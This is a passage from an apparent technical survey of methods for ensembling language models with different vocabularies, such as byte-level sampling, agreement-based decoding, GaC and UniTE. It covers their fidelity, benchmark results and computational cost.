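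A common repair, token healing, deletes the last token of the prompt and lets the model write it again, allowing only tokens that begin with the deleted text. Hayase and colleagues measured how often OLMo2-1B correctly predicted the next character of English text. Accuracy rose from 29.5% without a repair to 71.6% with one token deleted and 76.3% with two, but fell to 75.4% with four. They suspect that when the model rewrites a longer stretch of text, it often splits it into tokens in an unusual way. Their method reached 81.6%.

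### Adding up every way to reach the text

Token healing falls short because it considers only some of the token sequences that could contain the text. Phan and colleagues add up all of them. In one of their examples the text so far is "yummy", and the tokenizer could be in the middle of any of three sequences:

- "yum", "my"
- "yum", "myu"
- "yum", "m", "yum"

The ordinary encoding keeps only the sequence "yum", "my". Token healing deletes "my" and looks for tokens that begin with those letters, so it also finds "myu" but misses the sequence with "m" and "yum".

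Phan and colleagues call these sequences cover encodings. A cover encoding is a valid token sequence that contains the whole text, and only its last token may run past the end. Any longer text that begins with "yummy" has exactly one encoding, which must begin with exactly one of the cover encodings. Adding their probabilities therefore counts every continuation once:

$$P(\text{text}) = \sum_{\text{cover encodings } c} P(c), \qquad P(b \mid \text{text}) = \frac{P(\text{text followed by } b)}{P(\text{text})}$$

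Here $P(\text{text})$ is the probability that the model's output begins with the text, and $b$ is a possible next byte.

To find the cover encodings, the program works backwards from the end of the text. At each position, it looks up all tokens that begin with the text from there to the end, encodes everything before that position in the usual way, and joins the two parts. It discards the result if it is not a valid sequence. The program needs this full search only once. When a byte is added, some of the cover encodings for the longer text are already in the program's list, because their last token includes the new byte. The others begin a new token at that byte, and one next-token distribution supplies their probabilities.

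### ByteSampler and the "hypot" example

ByteSampler, which Hayase and colleagues released in 2025 and published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, computes nearly the same sum with fewer model runs. It keeps the sequences in a tree, so that sequences with the same beginning share a branch. A token sequence belongs to the tree if it meets three conditions:

1. Its decoded text begins with the text so far.
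2. Without its last token, it does not run past the end of that text.
3. It is valid, meaning that the tokenizer would produce it.

Checking the third condition for a whole sequence at once would be slow, but with BPE it is enough to check each pair of neighbouring tokens. A sequence is valid exactly when every such pair is valid, because BPE never undoes a merge. If a merge would join the end of one token to the start of the next, the tokenizer never produces those two tokens side by side. If no merge crosses a token boundary, the tokenizer treats each token's text separately and returns the sequence unchanged.

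Hayase and colleagues illustrate the tree with the text "hypot". The version below uses invented tokens and probabilities. Suppose the tokenizer joins "o" with "thesis" and with "tenuse" before it joins "hyp" with "o", and never joins "o" with "tension". It then splits "hypothesis" into "hyp" and "othesis", but "hypotension" into "hypo" and "tension".

| Tokens | Valid | Probability | Next byte after "hypot" |
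|---|---|---|---|
| "hyp", "othesis" | yes | 0.020 × 0.60 = 0.0120 | h |
| "hyp", "otenuse" | yes | 0.020 × 0.15 = 0.0030 | e |
| "hypo", "tension" | yes | 0.010 × 0.50 = 0.0050 | e |
| "hypo", "thesis" | no | 0.010 × 0.01 = 0.0001 | (removed) |

The probabilities of the valid sequences add up to 0.020. Sequences where the next byte is "h" account for 0.012 and those where it is "e" account for 0.008, so "h" has a probability of 0.60 and "e" has 0.40. The ordinary encoding of "hypot" is "hypo" and "t". Since the tokenizer never continues that with "hesis", "enuse" or "ension", the simple sum would give both letters almost no probability. A complete tree also includes "hypo" and "t" followed by one more token that shows the next byte, but the example omits this for simplicity.

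If the program picks "h", it removes both sequences that continue with "e". If a sequence ends at the new end of the text, the program extends it with every valid next token. The tree stays small because only the last few bytes can still belong to different tokens, so all sequences share the same tokens before that point.

### What "exact" leaves out

Both papers call their methods exact, except that the methods leave out invalid sequences, such as "hypo" followed by "thesis", to which a trained model gives a little probability. They leave these out because the number of invalid sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text. The methods also differ slightly in which sequences they leave out, because Phan and colleagues do not require the last pair of tokens to be valid.

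Hayase and colleagues measured the loss by setting the probability of every invalid next token to zero. The prediction error on real text fell by 0.00029 nats per byte in OLMo2-1B, out of 1.056, and by 0.00021 in the 7B version. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms.) The 1B model's loss is tiny per byte but adds up to 0.29 nats over 1,000 bytes. If the rate is the same in text the model generates, the probability that a 1,000-byte text contains no invalid pair is $e^{-0.29}$, or about 0.75, so about a quarter of such texts contain at least one. This may be why earlier studies cited by Hayase and colleagues disagree on whether invalid sequences matter.

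The main check of fidelity compares ByteSampler's bits per character (lower is better) with the original model's on 100,000 English documents.

| Method | OLMo2-1B, English | Qwen3-1.7B, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, predicting tokens | 0.85 | 3.50 |
| ByteSampler, predicting characters | 0.87 | 3.43 |
| Ordinary encoding, predicting characters | 6.94 | 5.47 |

ByteSampler is slightly worse than the original model in English and slightly better in Chinese. Differences this small in both directions probably come from the measurement, which uses an average token length to convert tokens to characters. Converting to bytes therefore preserves nearly all of the model's predictive ability.

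This exactness applies to sampling, but most experiments in this field use greedy decoding. If a model gives " dog" 0.4, " cat" 0.3 and " car" 0.3, the most likely token is " dog", but the most likely letter after the space is "c", with a total of 0.6. So a single model can give different greedy answers over bytes and over tokens. In tests by Phan and colleagues, scores on TriviaQA changed by at most 0.3 points, but all three models did worse over bytes on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, by 1.9 to 3.6 points. Hayase and colleagues found that greedy decoding did slightly better over bytes, completing 82.4% of programs correctly, compared with 82.0% over tokens.

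### Which models qualify

The pairwise test holds for BPE but not for Unigram and WordPiece, two other ways of building a vocabulary. No single program covers every BPE model. ByteSampler works with the byte-level BPE tokenizers of Llama 3 and 4, Qwen, DeepSeek, OLMo, Phi and GPT-OSS. Phan and colleagues' method works with an older kind of BPE tokenizer, which Llama 2, the first Mistral models and Yi use. According to Hayase and colleagues, neither supports Gemma or Kimi K2.

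The split between the two groups comes from how newer tokenizers cut text into chunks before applying merges. In OLMo2, two spaces at the end of a text form one token, but if a digit follows, they become two single-space tokens. So a sequence of two single-space tokens is invalid on its own but valid as the start of a longer sequence. Phan and colleagues assume that this cannot happen, whereas ByteSampler keeps both possibilities in its tree until the next bytes determine which is right.

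A Llama 2 model can still be combined with a Llama 3 model, because their next-byte distributions can be combined regardless of which program computed each one. End-of-text markers are not bytes, so an ensemble still has to match them between models. ByteSampler automatically matches the start and end markers, but a person has to match any others.

### Ensembles over bytes

In the James example, both models begin the next word with " J" about nine times in ten. If no other tokens begin with " J", the next-byte probabilities are:

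| Text so far | Next byte | Model A | Model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "King J" | a | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| "King J" | o | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| "King Jam" | e | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

When the ensemble writes "James", model A's probability for " James" counts towards "a", "m", "e" and "s" in turn, and so does model B's probability for " Jam" followed by "es". Each model's tree still contains every valid way to split the text, so neither model has to continue from a split that it would not make itself.

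Phan and colleagues averaged the next-byte distributions of the two best models on each benchmark. The general models were Llama 2 7B, Yi-1.5-6B and Mistral-7B, and the programming models were Yi-Coder-1.5B and two sizes of CodeLlama. MBPP is another set of programming problems. All scores use next-byte probabilities.

| Benchmark | Best model | Second-best model | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.4 | 62.1 | 65.4 |
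| PIQA | 80.3 | 78.5 | 80.7 |
| NQ | 28.8 | 23.4 | 30.0 |
| TriviaQA | 63.5 | 58.1 | 64.2 |
| GSM8K | 61.5 | 39.0 | 55.8 |
| HumanEval | 36.5 | 33.5 | 42.1 |
| MBPP | 53.6 | 47.4 | 53.6 |

The ensemble beat the better model in five cases out of seven. It scored 5.7 points below the better model on GSM8K, where the two models were more than 22 points apart. This shows that a large gap in ability is harmful even when the program handles the vocabularies correctly.

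Hayase and colleagues combined three small models from 2024 and 2025 in the same way, with equal weights and greedy decoding. The Jeopardy, TriviaQA and WikidataQA benchmarks test whether models can recall facts, DROP and SQuAD test whether they can answer questions about a passage, and LAMBADA tests whether they can supply the last word of a story.

| Task | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo2-1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Ensemble |
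|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 97.4 | 83.8 | 83.1 | 97.8 |
| DROP | 47.0 | 40.9 | 29.9 | 47.9 |
| Jeopardy | 27.4 | 32.7 | 26.4 | 34.7 |
| LAMBADA | 72.7 | 62.8 | 51.0 | 75.5 |
| SQuAD | 84.5 | 80.2 | 69.4 | 83.6 |
| TriviaQA | 38.9 | 53.5 | 44.3 | 52.6 |
| WikidataQA | 68.9 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 71.9 |

The ensemble beat the best single model on five of the seven tasks. Qwen3 beat it on SQuAD and OLMo2 beat it on TriviaQA, each by 0.9 points. Each score has a margin of error of up to 1.4 points, and only the gains on Jeopardy, LAMBADA and WikidataQA, which are between 2 and 3 points, clearly exceed that. The best single model changed from task to task, but the ensemble was never much worse than it. All seven tasks have short answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether averaging over bytes avoids the losses that UniTE had in long reasoning. Hayase and colleagues also used ByteSampler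 for proxy-tuning, in which a small OLMo2 model steered a larger Llama model.

Neither paper compares byte ensembles with MinED, EVA, DeePEn, GaC or UniTE. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does compare them with GaC and UniTE, using Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4. Both methods scored below the average of the two models being combined. But the byte ensembles that scored best also combined the models by a different rule, so their better scores may not be due to using bytes.

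Their argument against averaging applies to any vocabulary. Averaging two models' probabilities for complete answers and sampling from the result is the same as flipping a coin to choose which model answers, so the expected accuracy is the average of the two models' accuracies. A product of the probabilities can do better because it favours answers to which both models give high probability. On a word-sorting task, Llama scored 37.1% and Phi-4 26.2%, while averaging gave 33.6% and the product gave 44.2%. The argument does not apply when a program always picks the likeliest byte or answer, which is how the averages in the two tables above could beat the best model.

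A product of complete-answer probabilities is hard to sample from, because that would require scoring every possible answer. Chan and colleagues approximate the sampling with a program that generates ten candidate texts in parallel, byte by byte. At intervals, the program drops candidates that score badly under the combined models and continues with copies of those that score well.

### Agreement-based ensembling

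Generating bytes takes several times as many steps as generating tokens. Agreement-based ensembling lets each model keep its own tokens and requires only that the models' texts do not contradict each other. Wicks, Ravisankar and colleagues (2025) developed it for machine translation in *Token-level Ensembling of Models with Different Vocabularies*.

The program stores one shared text, and each model has its own token sequence for all of that text or for the beginning of it. The models agree if each model's text is the beginning of the longest one. For example, "King Jam" agrees with "King James" but not with "King John". Once a model has ended its text, each model's text must instead be the beginning of the shortest finished text.

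At each step the program looks for the best pair of next tokens that keeps the texts in agreement. With vocabularies of 100,000 tokens there would be 10 billion pairs, so it does not try them all:

1. It ranks each model's tokens by probability and starts with the pair of top tokens.
2. If the resulting texts agree, it accepts the pair.
3. If they do not, it adds two pairs to a waiting list, each of which replaces one of the tokens with that model's next-ranked token. It then takes the best-scoring pair from the list and returns to step 2.

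A pair's score is the average of the two models' scores for their texts so far. Each model's score is the logarithm of its text's probability, divided by the number of tokens. Without the division, a model that splits the same text into more tokens would get a lower score. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so this method is closer to multiplying the models' probabilities than to averaging them.

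In the James example, the top tokens are " James" for model A (0.50) and " Jam" for model B (0.60). Their texts agree, so the program accepts the first pair it tries. Model A is now two letters ahead, so it waits while model B adds the next token. That token must agree with the remaining "es", and B gives "es" a probability of 0.95. Both models have now written "King James" in the tokens they would normally use. A model that is catching up may pick a token that runs past the shared text, and then the other model waits. No model has to end a token where another model's token ended, and it is this requirement that causes the prompt boundary problem.

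But the search can commit to a text too early. If A's top token were " Jamaica", B's " Jam" would agree with it just as well, and B would then have to generate "aica", to which it gives almost no probability. Wicks and colleagues reduce this risk with beam search, which keeps the five best candidate texts at each step. B's low probability for "aica" lowers the score of the text with "Jamaica", which can then drop out of the five.

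### Translation results

Wicks and colleagues trained four English–German translation models with vocabularies of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens and combined them at different stages of training. They scored the translations with BLEU, which counts words and phrases shared with a reference translation, and COMET, a neural network trained to judge translations. Combining the 8,000-token and 64,000-token models improved COMET scores except when one of the models had barely begun training.

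They also combined models with the same vocabulary, where ordinary averaging is possible. Averaging raised BLEU by 0.16 points on average, and agreement-based ensembling raised it by 1.07. The larger gain is surprising because agreement-based ensembling was designed for models that can't be averaged. One reason may be that it multiplies probabilities. Another is that its search finds better translations. When the translations from the joint run and from each of the two models alone were scored with the 8,000-token model, the joint translation was the likeliest 2,207 times, and one of the other two was the likeliest only 208 times. Since the joint translation usually has a higher probability under each model than the one found by that model's own search, some of the gain comes from better search rather than pooled knowledge.

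The results for existing models were mixed. Tower is a 7B language model tuned for translation. NLLB is the translation model that Huang and colleagues used with DeePEn, here in its 3.3B version. The table gives BLEU scores for translations from English.

| Models | Czech | Spanish | Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB alone | 26.8 | 43.2 | 26.3 |
| Tower alone | 14.1 | 41.0 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 19.6 | 37.1 | 20.3 |
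| NLLB and Tower | 24.0 | 44.4 | 24.1 |
| NLLB and Llama | 25.3 | 42.7 | 26.2 |
| Tower and Llama | 21.7 | 42.0 | 22.4 |

Tower and Llama together did better than either model alone in all three languages, even in Ukrainian, which Tower alone translates very poorly. In German, the pair scored 1.4 BLEU points higher than the better of the two. But NLLB alone beat the pair in every language. Only one of the nine combinations, NLLB and Tower in Spanish, beat the best single model available. COMET showed more losses than BLEU, so some translations that share more words with the reference may read less well.

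Joint generation also prevented some failures. Given a line of meaningless characters to translate, two of the small models repeated symbols endlessly, and a 3B Llama model replied in German that the text seemed to be missing. Every pair of these models copied the line correctly. Wicks and colleagues suggest that one might train a small guide model to limit a larger model's unwanted behavior in this way, but they did not test it.

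Translation suits this method because the source text leaves the models few choices, so their top tokens usually agree. In open-ended writing, one model might begin with "The" and the other with "In". The program would then have to search further down both models' ranked lists of tokens, which takes longer and may end with a pair that neither model rates highly. Wicks and colleagues expect the method to do worse on open-ended tasks.

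### Waiting for a common boundary

Models can also generate text separately until they reach a point where all their tokenizers can split it. In *Cool-Fusion* (Liu, Quan and colleagues, 2024), each model writes a short segment, usually a word, that ends at such a point. Every model then scores every segment by perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns the text a higher probability. All models continue from the segment with the lowest average perplexity. After "LLMs are", for example, Llama 3 wrote "not", with an average perplexity of 15.9, and Phi-3 wrote "trained", with an average of 152.2, so the program chose "not".

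No mapping between vocabularies is needed, because each model scores the segments in its own tokens. But Cool-Fusion only chooses between the segments that each model ranks first. An ensemble can select a word that every model ranks second, but Cool-Fusion can't, because no model would generate that word.

The abstract reports a gain of 17.4% on GSM8K over Llama 3 8B, the best of the three models, which scored 69.14% alone. Choosing segments gained 8.0%. Letting the three models write complete answers and picking the one with the lowest average perplexity gained 12.5%, and doing both gained 17.4%. So for these models, the simpler method of comparing finished answers worked better than choosing segments.

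*Dynamic Collaboration of Multi-Language Models based on Minimal Complete Semantic Units* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) returns to averaging, but over units that are each a whole word, a number or a punctuation mark. If a model's candidate token is only part of a word, the model continues until the word is complete, and the program multiplies the probabilities of the pieces. In the James example, model B's probability for the name is 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57. The average with A's 0.50 is 0.535, well above the 0.35 for " John". This method includes the factor that UniTE leaves out, but it requires running the model again for each incomplete word.

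At each step the program keeps each model's five most likely words, drops models whose distributions are far from the others', and averages the remaining distributions. Hao and colleagues combined Qwen2-7B, Llama 3 8B and GLM-4-9B. On GSM8K the method scored 85.1, compared with 82.3 for the best single model, 82.1 for DeePEn and 81.9 for GaC. Its averages for mathematical, commonsense and symbolic reasoning were 1.3 to 2.5 points above those of GaC and DeePEn. Those two methods average all three models at every step, so dropping outliers may explain part of the difference. EVA's large gain on GSM8K also depended on a similar filter.

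Whole words have their own problem, because part of one word can be another word. Model B's " Jam" is a complete word, but in this sentence it nearly always begins "James". To get the probability of the word "Jam", the program would have to multiply 0.60 by the probability that the word ends there, and the published formula doesn't include that factor. Hao and colleagues treat every Chinese token as complete, but one vocabulary may have a single token for a two-character word that another splits into two, so the vocabularies still don't match.

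## How faithful is the combined distribution to the models that went in?

In the James example, "James" is the most likely name under both models, so a faithful combination should favour it too. The first row of the table shows the distribution that averaging would give if the models shared a vocabulary, and the other rows should be compared with it. If model B had " James" as a token, it would give that token a probability of 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57, leaving 0.03 for other words that begin with "Jam". The first row averages these numbers with model A's. The other rows show the distributions that GaC and UniTE produce from the same predictions, with A as UniTE's primary model and plain rescaling.

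| Method | " James" | " John" | " Jam" | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average by text | 0.535 | 0.350 | 0.025 | James |
| GaC | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.310 | John |
| UniTE | 0.472 | 0.317 | 0.211 | James |

GaC gets "John" exactly right but gives " James" less than half the probability it should have. UniTE's numbers cover only these three candidates, so to compare them fairly, the average by text must first be rescaled to 0.588, 0.385 and 0.027. UniTE still picks the right name, but compared with those values, it is too low for both names and almost eight times too high for " Jam", because it counts B's 0.60 twice.

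Averaging over bytes comes closest to the average by text. Once the ensemble has written " J", it gives "a" a probability of 0.616 and "o" 0.384, while the average by text implies 0.615 and 0.385. The difference of 0.001 arises because the program averages one step at a time, not because the vocabularies differ.

### Greedy choice and sampling

Greedy decoding makes GaC's mistake look worse than it is, because it picks " John" every time even though " John" leads " Jam" by only 0.04. Sampling picks each token in proportion to its probability. Sampling from GaC's average is the same as picking model $i$ with probability $\lambda_i$ and sampling a token from that model alone, as in the one-model-at-a-time method of Fu and colleagues. Either way, token $t$ comes up with probability $\sum_i \lambda_i\,p_i(t)$.

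With two equally weighted models, a coin toss at every step decides which one generates the next token. A generates " James" half the time it is chosen, and B generates " Jam" 60% of the time. B's probability for the name is included in that 60%, but it counts towards "James" only if "es" comes next.

The second coin toss chooses which model continues the word. After " Jam", B gives "es" a probability of 0.95 and A gives it almost zero, so the average is about 0.475. Sampling therefore produces "James" with a probability of 0.25 + 0.31 × 0.475, or about 0.40, compared with 0.35 for "John". It produces some other word beginning with "Jam" 16% of the time, when the correct figure is 2.5%. If the model that began the word also finished it, "James" would have a probability of 0.25 + 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.535, which matches the average by text. The error that remains under sampling therefore comes from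 switching models in the middle of a word.

Fu and colleagues point out that the equivalence fails for greedy decoding, because the most likely token under the average depends on all the models. With sampling, it held up well in their tests. They combined OpenChat, DeepSeek-7B and Mistral-7B, using UniTE's method to align the vocabularies, and compared averaging all three models with picking one at random. Across four benchmarks and two settings of $k$, the scores never differed by more than 0.81 points.

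### Averaging step by step or over whole texts

An average over whole texts gives a text $x$ the probability $\sum_i w_i\,p_i(x)$. The probability of the next piece $b$ after that text is then

$$P(b \mid x) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i(x)\,p_i(b \mid x)}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j(x)}$$

Each model's weight is now multiplied by $p_i(x)$, the probability it gave to the text so far. A program that averages step by step keeps the weights fixed. The difference hardly matters in the James example, because the models give " J" nearly the same probability, 0.92 and 0.90. But it can grow with the length of the text. If one model gives every token twice the probability that the other does, its weight relative to the other's increases 1,024-fold after ten tokens.

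Suppose two models complete the sentence "The band comes from". The first always writes "New York". The second writes "Los Angeles" 99% of the time and "New Orleans" otherwise. Averaging their probabilities for whole texts gives "New Orleans" 0.005. Averaging step by step gives "New" 0.505, and then " York" and " Orleans" 0.5 each, so "New Orleans" comes out about a quarter of the time even though neither model favours it.

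The effect would occur even if the two models in this example had identical vocabularies, and neither a perfect mapping nor averaging over bytes would remove it. Because of this effect, averaging step by step over bytes, over tokens and over words gives three somewhat different distributions, so there is no single distribution against which to measure fidelity.

The gap can be much wider when the rule multiplies probabilities. Chan and colleagues gave GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and generated 200 completions meant to suit both, using a search that multiplied the two next-token distributions at each step. They scored each completion by this step-by-step product and by the product of its two whole-text probabilities, then compared both scores with the probability GPT-2 gives the same completion after "My favorite physicist and author is". The whole-text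 scores had a correlation of 0.958 with that probability, and the step-by-step scores only 0.090. The step-by-step product overrates "a great guy", because "a" is a likely next token after both prompts, and underrates "Carl Sagan". This is one pair of prompts and an old model, but since there is only one vocabulary, the whole difference comes from working step by step.

A step-by-step average can be more accurate than any of its models, whereas the expected accuracy of a whole-text average lies between theirs. When Fu and colleagues sampled from Qwen2.5-3B and a 1.5B mathematics model of the same family, the two models scored 79.77 and 79.39 on GSM8K, and their step-by-step average scored 83.14. Some of the gain may come from keeping only each model's five most likely tokens, and some from reporting the best of several weightings, but the result fits the idea that models can correct each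 other during generation.

### Four kinds of error

The errors that do come from vocabularies fall into four groups.

| Error | In the James example | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Lost probability | B's support does not reach " James" | exact matching, GaC; EVA for tokens without any match left after pruning |
| Double counting | B's 0.60 counts for " James" and for " Jam" | UniTE; EVA when a token's scores add up to more than 1 |
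| Shifted meaning | A's " James" turns into " Games" | MinED, EVA, DeePEn |
| Unusual token sequence | A has to continue from " Jam" | MinED, EVA, DeePEn, GaC, UniTE |

GaC and UniTE also slightly change what a prediction means when they add A's 0.02 for " Jam" to B's 0.60, because the identical tokens begin different words. UniTE can change the meaning more when a tokenizer adds a space, as in the "epineph rine" case. Averaging over bytes avoids all four errors, apart from the small probability it discards with invalid token sequences. Agreement-based ensembling also avoids them, because each model keeps its own tokens.

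Lost and double-counted probabilities distort the numbers, but every token with a high average is still one that some model predicted. A shift in meaning is worse, since it can put the highest probability on text that no model predicted, such as "assachusetts". Unlike the other three, an unusual token sequence can outlast the step that caused it, and how long it lasts depends on the program. GaC encodes each chosen token separately, so " Jam" and "es" stay in model A's sequence for the rest of the answer. When Chijiwa and colleagues ran the union-vocabulary method as a baseline, they followed UniTE's procedure and re-encoded all the earlier text before each prediction, which repairs the split once the name is complete. Two programs that average over a merged vocabulary can therefore give different results on long answers.

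There is some evidence from single models that unusual token sequences cause confusion. In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) bracketed 5% of the content words in news articles and instructed open models of up to 30 billion parameters to replace only those words. In a noticeable share of more than 11,000 trials, the model repeated the original word in different tokens, for example "un", "bel" and "ievable" for "unbelievable". They conclude that models treat two token sequences for the same word as different words.

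The brackets may account for many of these cases. In Gemma3-4B, 72% of them replaced a single token with another single token, and the usual difference was a leading space. A word right after a bracket has no space before it, so a model that copies the word without the bracket puts the space back and produces a different token. The brackets don't as easily explain the cases, about 20%, where a word was split into more tokens in the output than in the input. The experiment also measures what models write, whereas an ensemble depends on how well they predict after an unusual split. The sixtyfold drop that Hayase and colleagues measured after "Hello wor" is more direct evidence of that.

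### Head-to-head tests

Yao and colleagues ran UniTE, DeePEn and GaC on the same models, with OpenChat as the primary model and either Mistral-7B or DeepSeek-7B as its partner. The last three columns show the change from OpenChat's own score.

| Benchmark | OpenChat alone | UniTE | DeePEn | GaC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 73.46 | −0.15 | −0.40 | −10.61 |
| PIQA | 87.10 | +0.40 | −11.06 | −19.25 |
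| MMLU | 60.80 | +1.33 | +1.11 | −5.65 |
| ARC-C | 78.05 | +0.65 | −5.91 | −5.01 |
| TriviaQA | 61.77 | +4.03 | +5.47 | +0.45 |
| NQ | 31.08 | +0.70 | −2.82 | −10.36 |
| Average | 65.38 | +1.16 | −2.27 | −8.41 |

The averages make all three methods look slightly better than they should, because Mistral alone beat OpenChat on TriviaQA, scoring 64.30. Compared with the best single model on each benchmark, the average changes are +0.74, −2.69 and −8.83. In a second test with Llama 3 8B and Qwen2-7B, UniTE scored 2.33 points above Qwen2 and GaC scored 0.41 below it, while DeePEn ran out of memory.

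These results are hard to reconcile with GaC's own paper, where GaC gained about 2 to 3 points with four of five pairs of large models. Yu and colleagues also combined OpenChat with a SOLAR model and got an average of 59.66, compared with 58.24 for the better of the two. The gap between the models' scores explains part of the difference. On GSM8K, OpenChat and SOLAR were 4.4 points apart, and GaC gained 1.4 points over the better one. In the test by Yao and colleagues, OpenChat was almost 14 points ahead of the next-best model. But on MMLU, OpenChat was only 1.5 points ahead, and GaC still lost 5.65 points.

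Differences in vocabulary probably explain little of it. If the partner on PIQA was Mistral, the second-best model there, the two vocabularies were nearly identical, so GaC's zeros would almost never matter and GaC and UniTE should make nearly the same choices. Yet they are almost 20 points apart on PIQA, and GaC's 67.85 is lower than any of the three models scored alone. When Zeng and colleagues ran both methods on PIQA, the scores were 85.67 and 85.64 with two models and identical with three.

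So something else in the setup probably lowered GaC's scores, possibly the method of choosing each token. GaC as published samples from the average, whereas UniTE takes the most likely token, and Yao and colleagues found that greedy choice beats sampling on PIQA and ARC-C. Yao and colleagues also left out GaC's option of combining only where one model is unsure, because it lowered performance. This omission cannot explain the losses, since Yu and colleagues got their main gains without the option.

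The ranking of UniTE above DeePEn is not secure either. In their experiment on vocabulary size, Yao and colleagues ran both methods on pairs of models with similar scores, once with each model as the pivot:

| Benchmark | Models | UniTE, better pivot | DeePEn, better pivot | DeePEn, other pivot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | DeepSeek, Mistral | 62.77 | 61.28 | 55.00 |
| PIQA | DeepSeek, Mistral | 81.81 | 77.65 | 76.32 |
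| MMLU | DeepSeek, Llama 2 | 48.90 | 54.09 | 52.81 |
| ARC-C | DeepSeek, Llama 2 | 60.16 | 62.39 | 60.00 |
| NQ | Yi, Mistral | 24.76 | 25.26 | 22.80 |
| ARC-C | Yi, Mistral | 76.54 | 77.86 | 76.50 |

With the better pivot, DeePEn beat UniTE in four of the table's six rows. The last two columns show that DeePEn's score changed by 1.3 to 6.3 points when the other model became the pivot. This bears on fidelity because an equally weighted average does not depend on which model is the pivot.

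Each of these methods tends to win in the paper that introduces it. DeePEn beat MinED in the tests of Huang and colleagues, UniTE beat DeePEn and GaC here, and the word-based method of Hao and colleagues beat GaC and DeePEn. These comparisons could still be fair, since people know best how to set up their own method and some methods are sensitive to their settings. With a step size tuned on another task, DeePEn scored almost 5 points lower on ARC-C, close to the 5.91 it lost in the first table.

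For this reason, the comparison by Zeng and colleagues, published in the Findings of EACL 2026, deserves more weight. They propose a correction that can be added to any of the methods, so they had little reason to favor one method over another. They ran DeePEn on only three benchmarks (PIQA, NQ and MMLU), so the averages below use those three for every method, without the correction.

| Method | Two models | Three models |
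|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 62.37 | 62.37 |
| EVA | 62.81 | 62.53 |
| DeePEn | 62.04 | 62.36 |
| GaC | 61.30 | 61.20 |
| UniTE | 60.81 | 60.76 |
| MinED | 59.64 | 57.07 |

The two methods that use embeddings came first. GaC scored slightly higher than UniTE, whereas Yao and colleagues found the reverse. GaC also led UniTE over all six benchmarks, by 0.6 points with two models and 1.2 with three. None of the methods gained much. Excluding DeePEn, the ensemble scored below the best single model in 37 of the full test's 48 combinations of method, benchmark and number of models. The correction turned 17 of those losses into gains.

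Two groups that did not develop UniTE have tested it, with conflicting results. Fu and colleagues used almost the same three models as Yao and colleagues. With five candidates per model, and after a search for the best weights, the ensemble beat the best single model on all four benchmarks by 0.76 to 1.61 points. Chan and colleagues found that UniTE and GaC both scored below the average of the two models being combined. They note that their models differed widely in accuracy, a setting in which Yao and colleagues had already reported poor results. Averaging the models' probabilities for whole texts would have matched their average accuracy, so both methods lost more accuracy than averaging alone would explain. The test does not separate the effect of vocabulary errors from that of combining predictions step by step.

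### Measuring fidelity directly

None of these scores measures fidelity. Accuracy depends on the final answer, and a badly distorted distribution can still lead to the right one, as UniTE's does for "James". When Zeng and colleagues deliberately corrupted up to 20% of the rows in the tables that map one vocabulary to another, average scores fell by only 4.25 points. Most vocabulary entries rarely appear in English answers, so a table can be wrong about many of them without lowering a benchmark score much, and then fail on names, code or another language.

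Accuracy can also rise while fidelity falls. EVA's filter, Zeng and colleagues' correction and the early stop in DeePEn's search all improve scores by departing from the plain average. Chan and colleagues estimated how close their own sampler's output is to the intended whole-text distribution, and compared this with accuracy. When the rule was the product of the two models' probabilities, or the smaller of them, a closer match mostly went with higher accuracy. For averaging, the correlation was weak and mostly negative. This is to be expected, because the models determine the accuracy of a true whole-text average, and a better approximation cannot raise it.

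A direct test would compare the combined distribution with a reference over bytes, which every model can supply whatever its vocabulary. Let $R(b \mid x)$ be the reference probability of byte $b$ after text $x$, and $Q(b \mid x)$ the probability that follows from the method under test, after adding up all the token sequences that lead to that byte. The KL divergence after text $x$ is

$$D(x) = \sum_b R(b \mid x)\,\log\frac{R(b \mid x)}{Q(b \mid x)}$$

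Summing it over each text sampled from the reference, then averaging over many of these texts, gives the divergence between the two distributions over whole texts.

The James example is small enough to do this by hand. The next table covers only continuations that begin with " J". It assumes sampling, and that every method can finish the word if it starts with " Jam". The reference is the average over whole texts.

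| Method | "James" | "John" | Other "Jam…" | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.588 | 0.385 | 0.027 | 0 |
| Bytes, step by step | 0.589 | 0.384 | 0.027 | below 0.00001 |
| UniTE | 0.572 | 0.317 | 0.111 | 0.05 |
| GaC | 0.437 | 0.385 | 0.179 | 0.12 |

The probabilities are invented, so the table illustrates the measure and does not rank the methods. On real text, UniTE gives a probability of 0 to everything outside its short list of candidates, and a single such zero makes the divergence infinite if the reference gives that text a nonzero probability. A tester would have to add a small probability for the missing tokens or use a bounded distance. For greedy decoding, it would be simpler and more informative to count how often the method's most likely continuation matches the reference's.

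## How much time and memory does each method add?

An ensemble takes more time and memory than a single model for three reasons. All the models have to run, usually at every step. The program has to align their vocabularies before it can combine their predictions. And if the chosen text changes how a model's earlier text splits into tokens, the program has to correct that model's KV cache, which stores results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess earlier tokens.

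### Running every model

A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 GB at two bytes per parameter, and a GPU has to read nearly all of it to produce one token. Two such models need about 32 GB and twice the computation, whichever method combines them.

Running the models on separate GPUs can avoid much of the extra time. When Yu and colleagues timed GaC on A100 GPUs, OpenChat alone took 28.01 milliseconds (ms) per token, SOLAR alone took 50.89 ms, and the two together took 51.32 ms. The ensemble took only 0.43 ms longer than SOLAR, the slower model, but almost twice as long as OpenChat.

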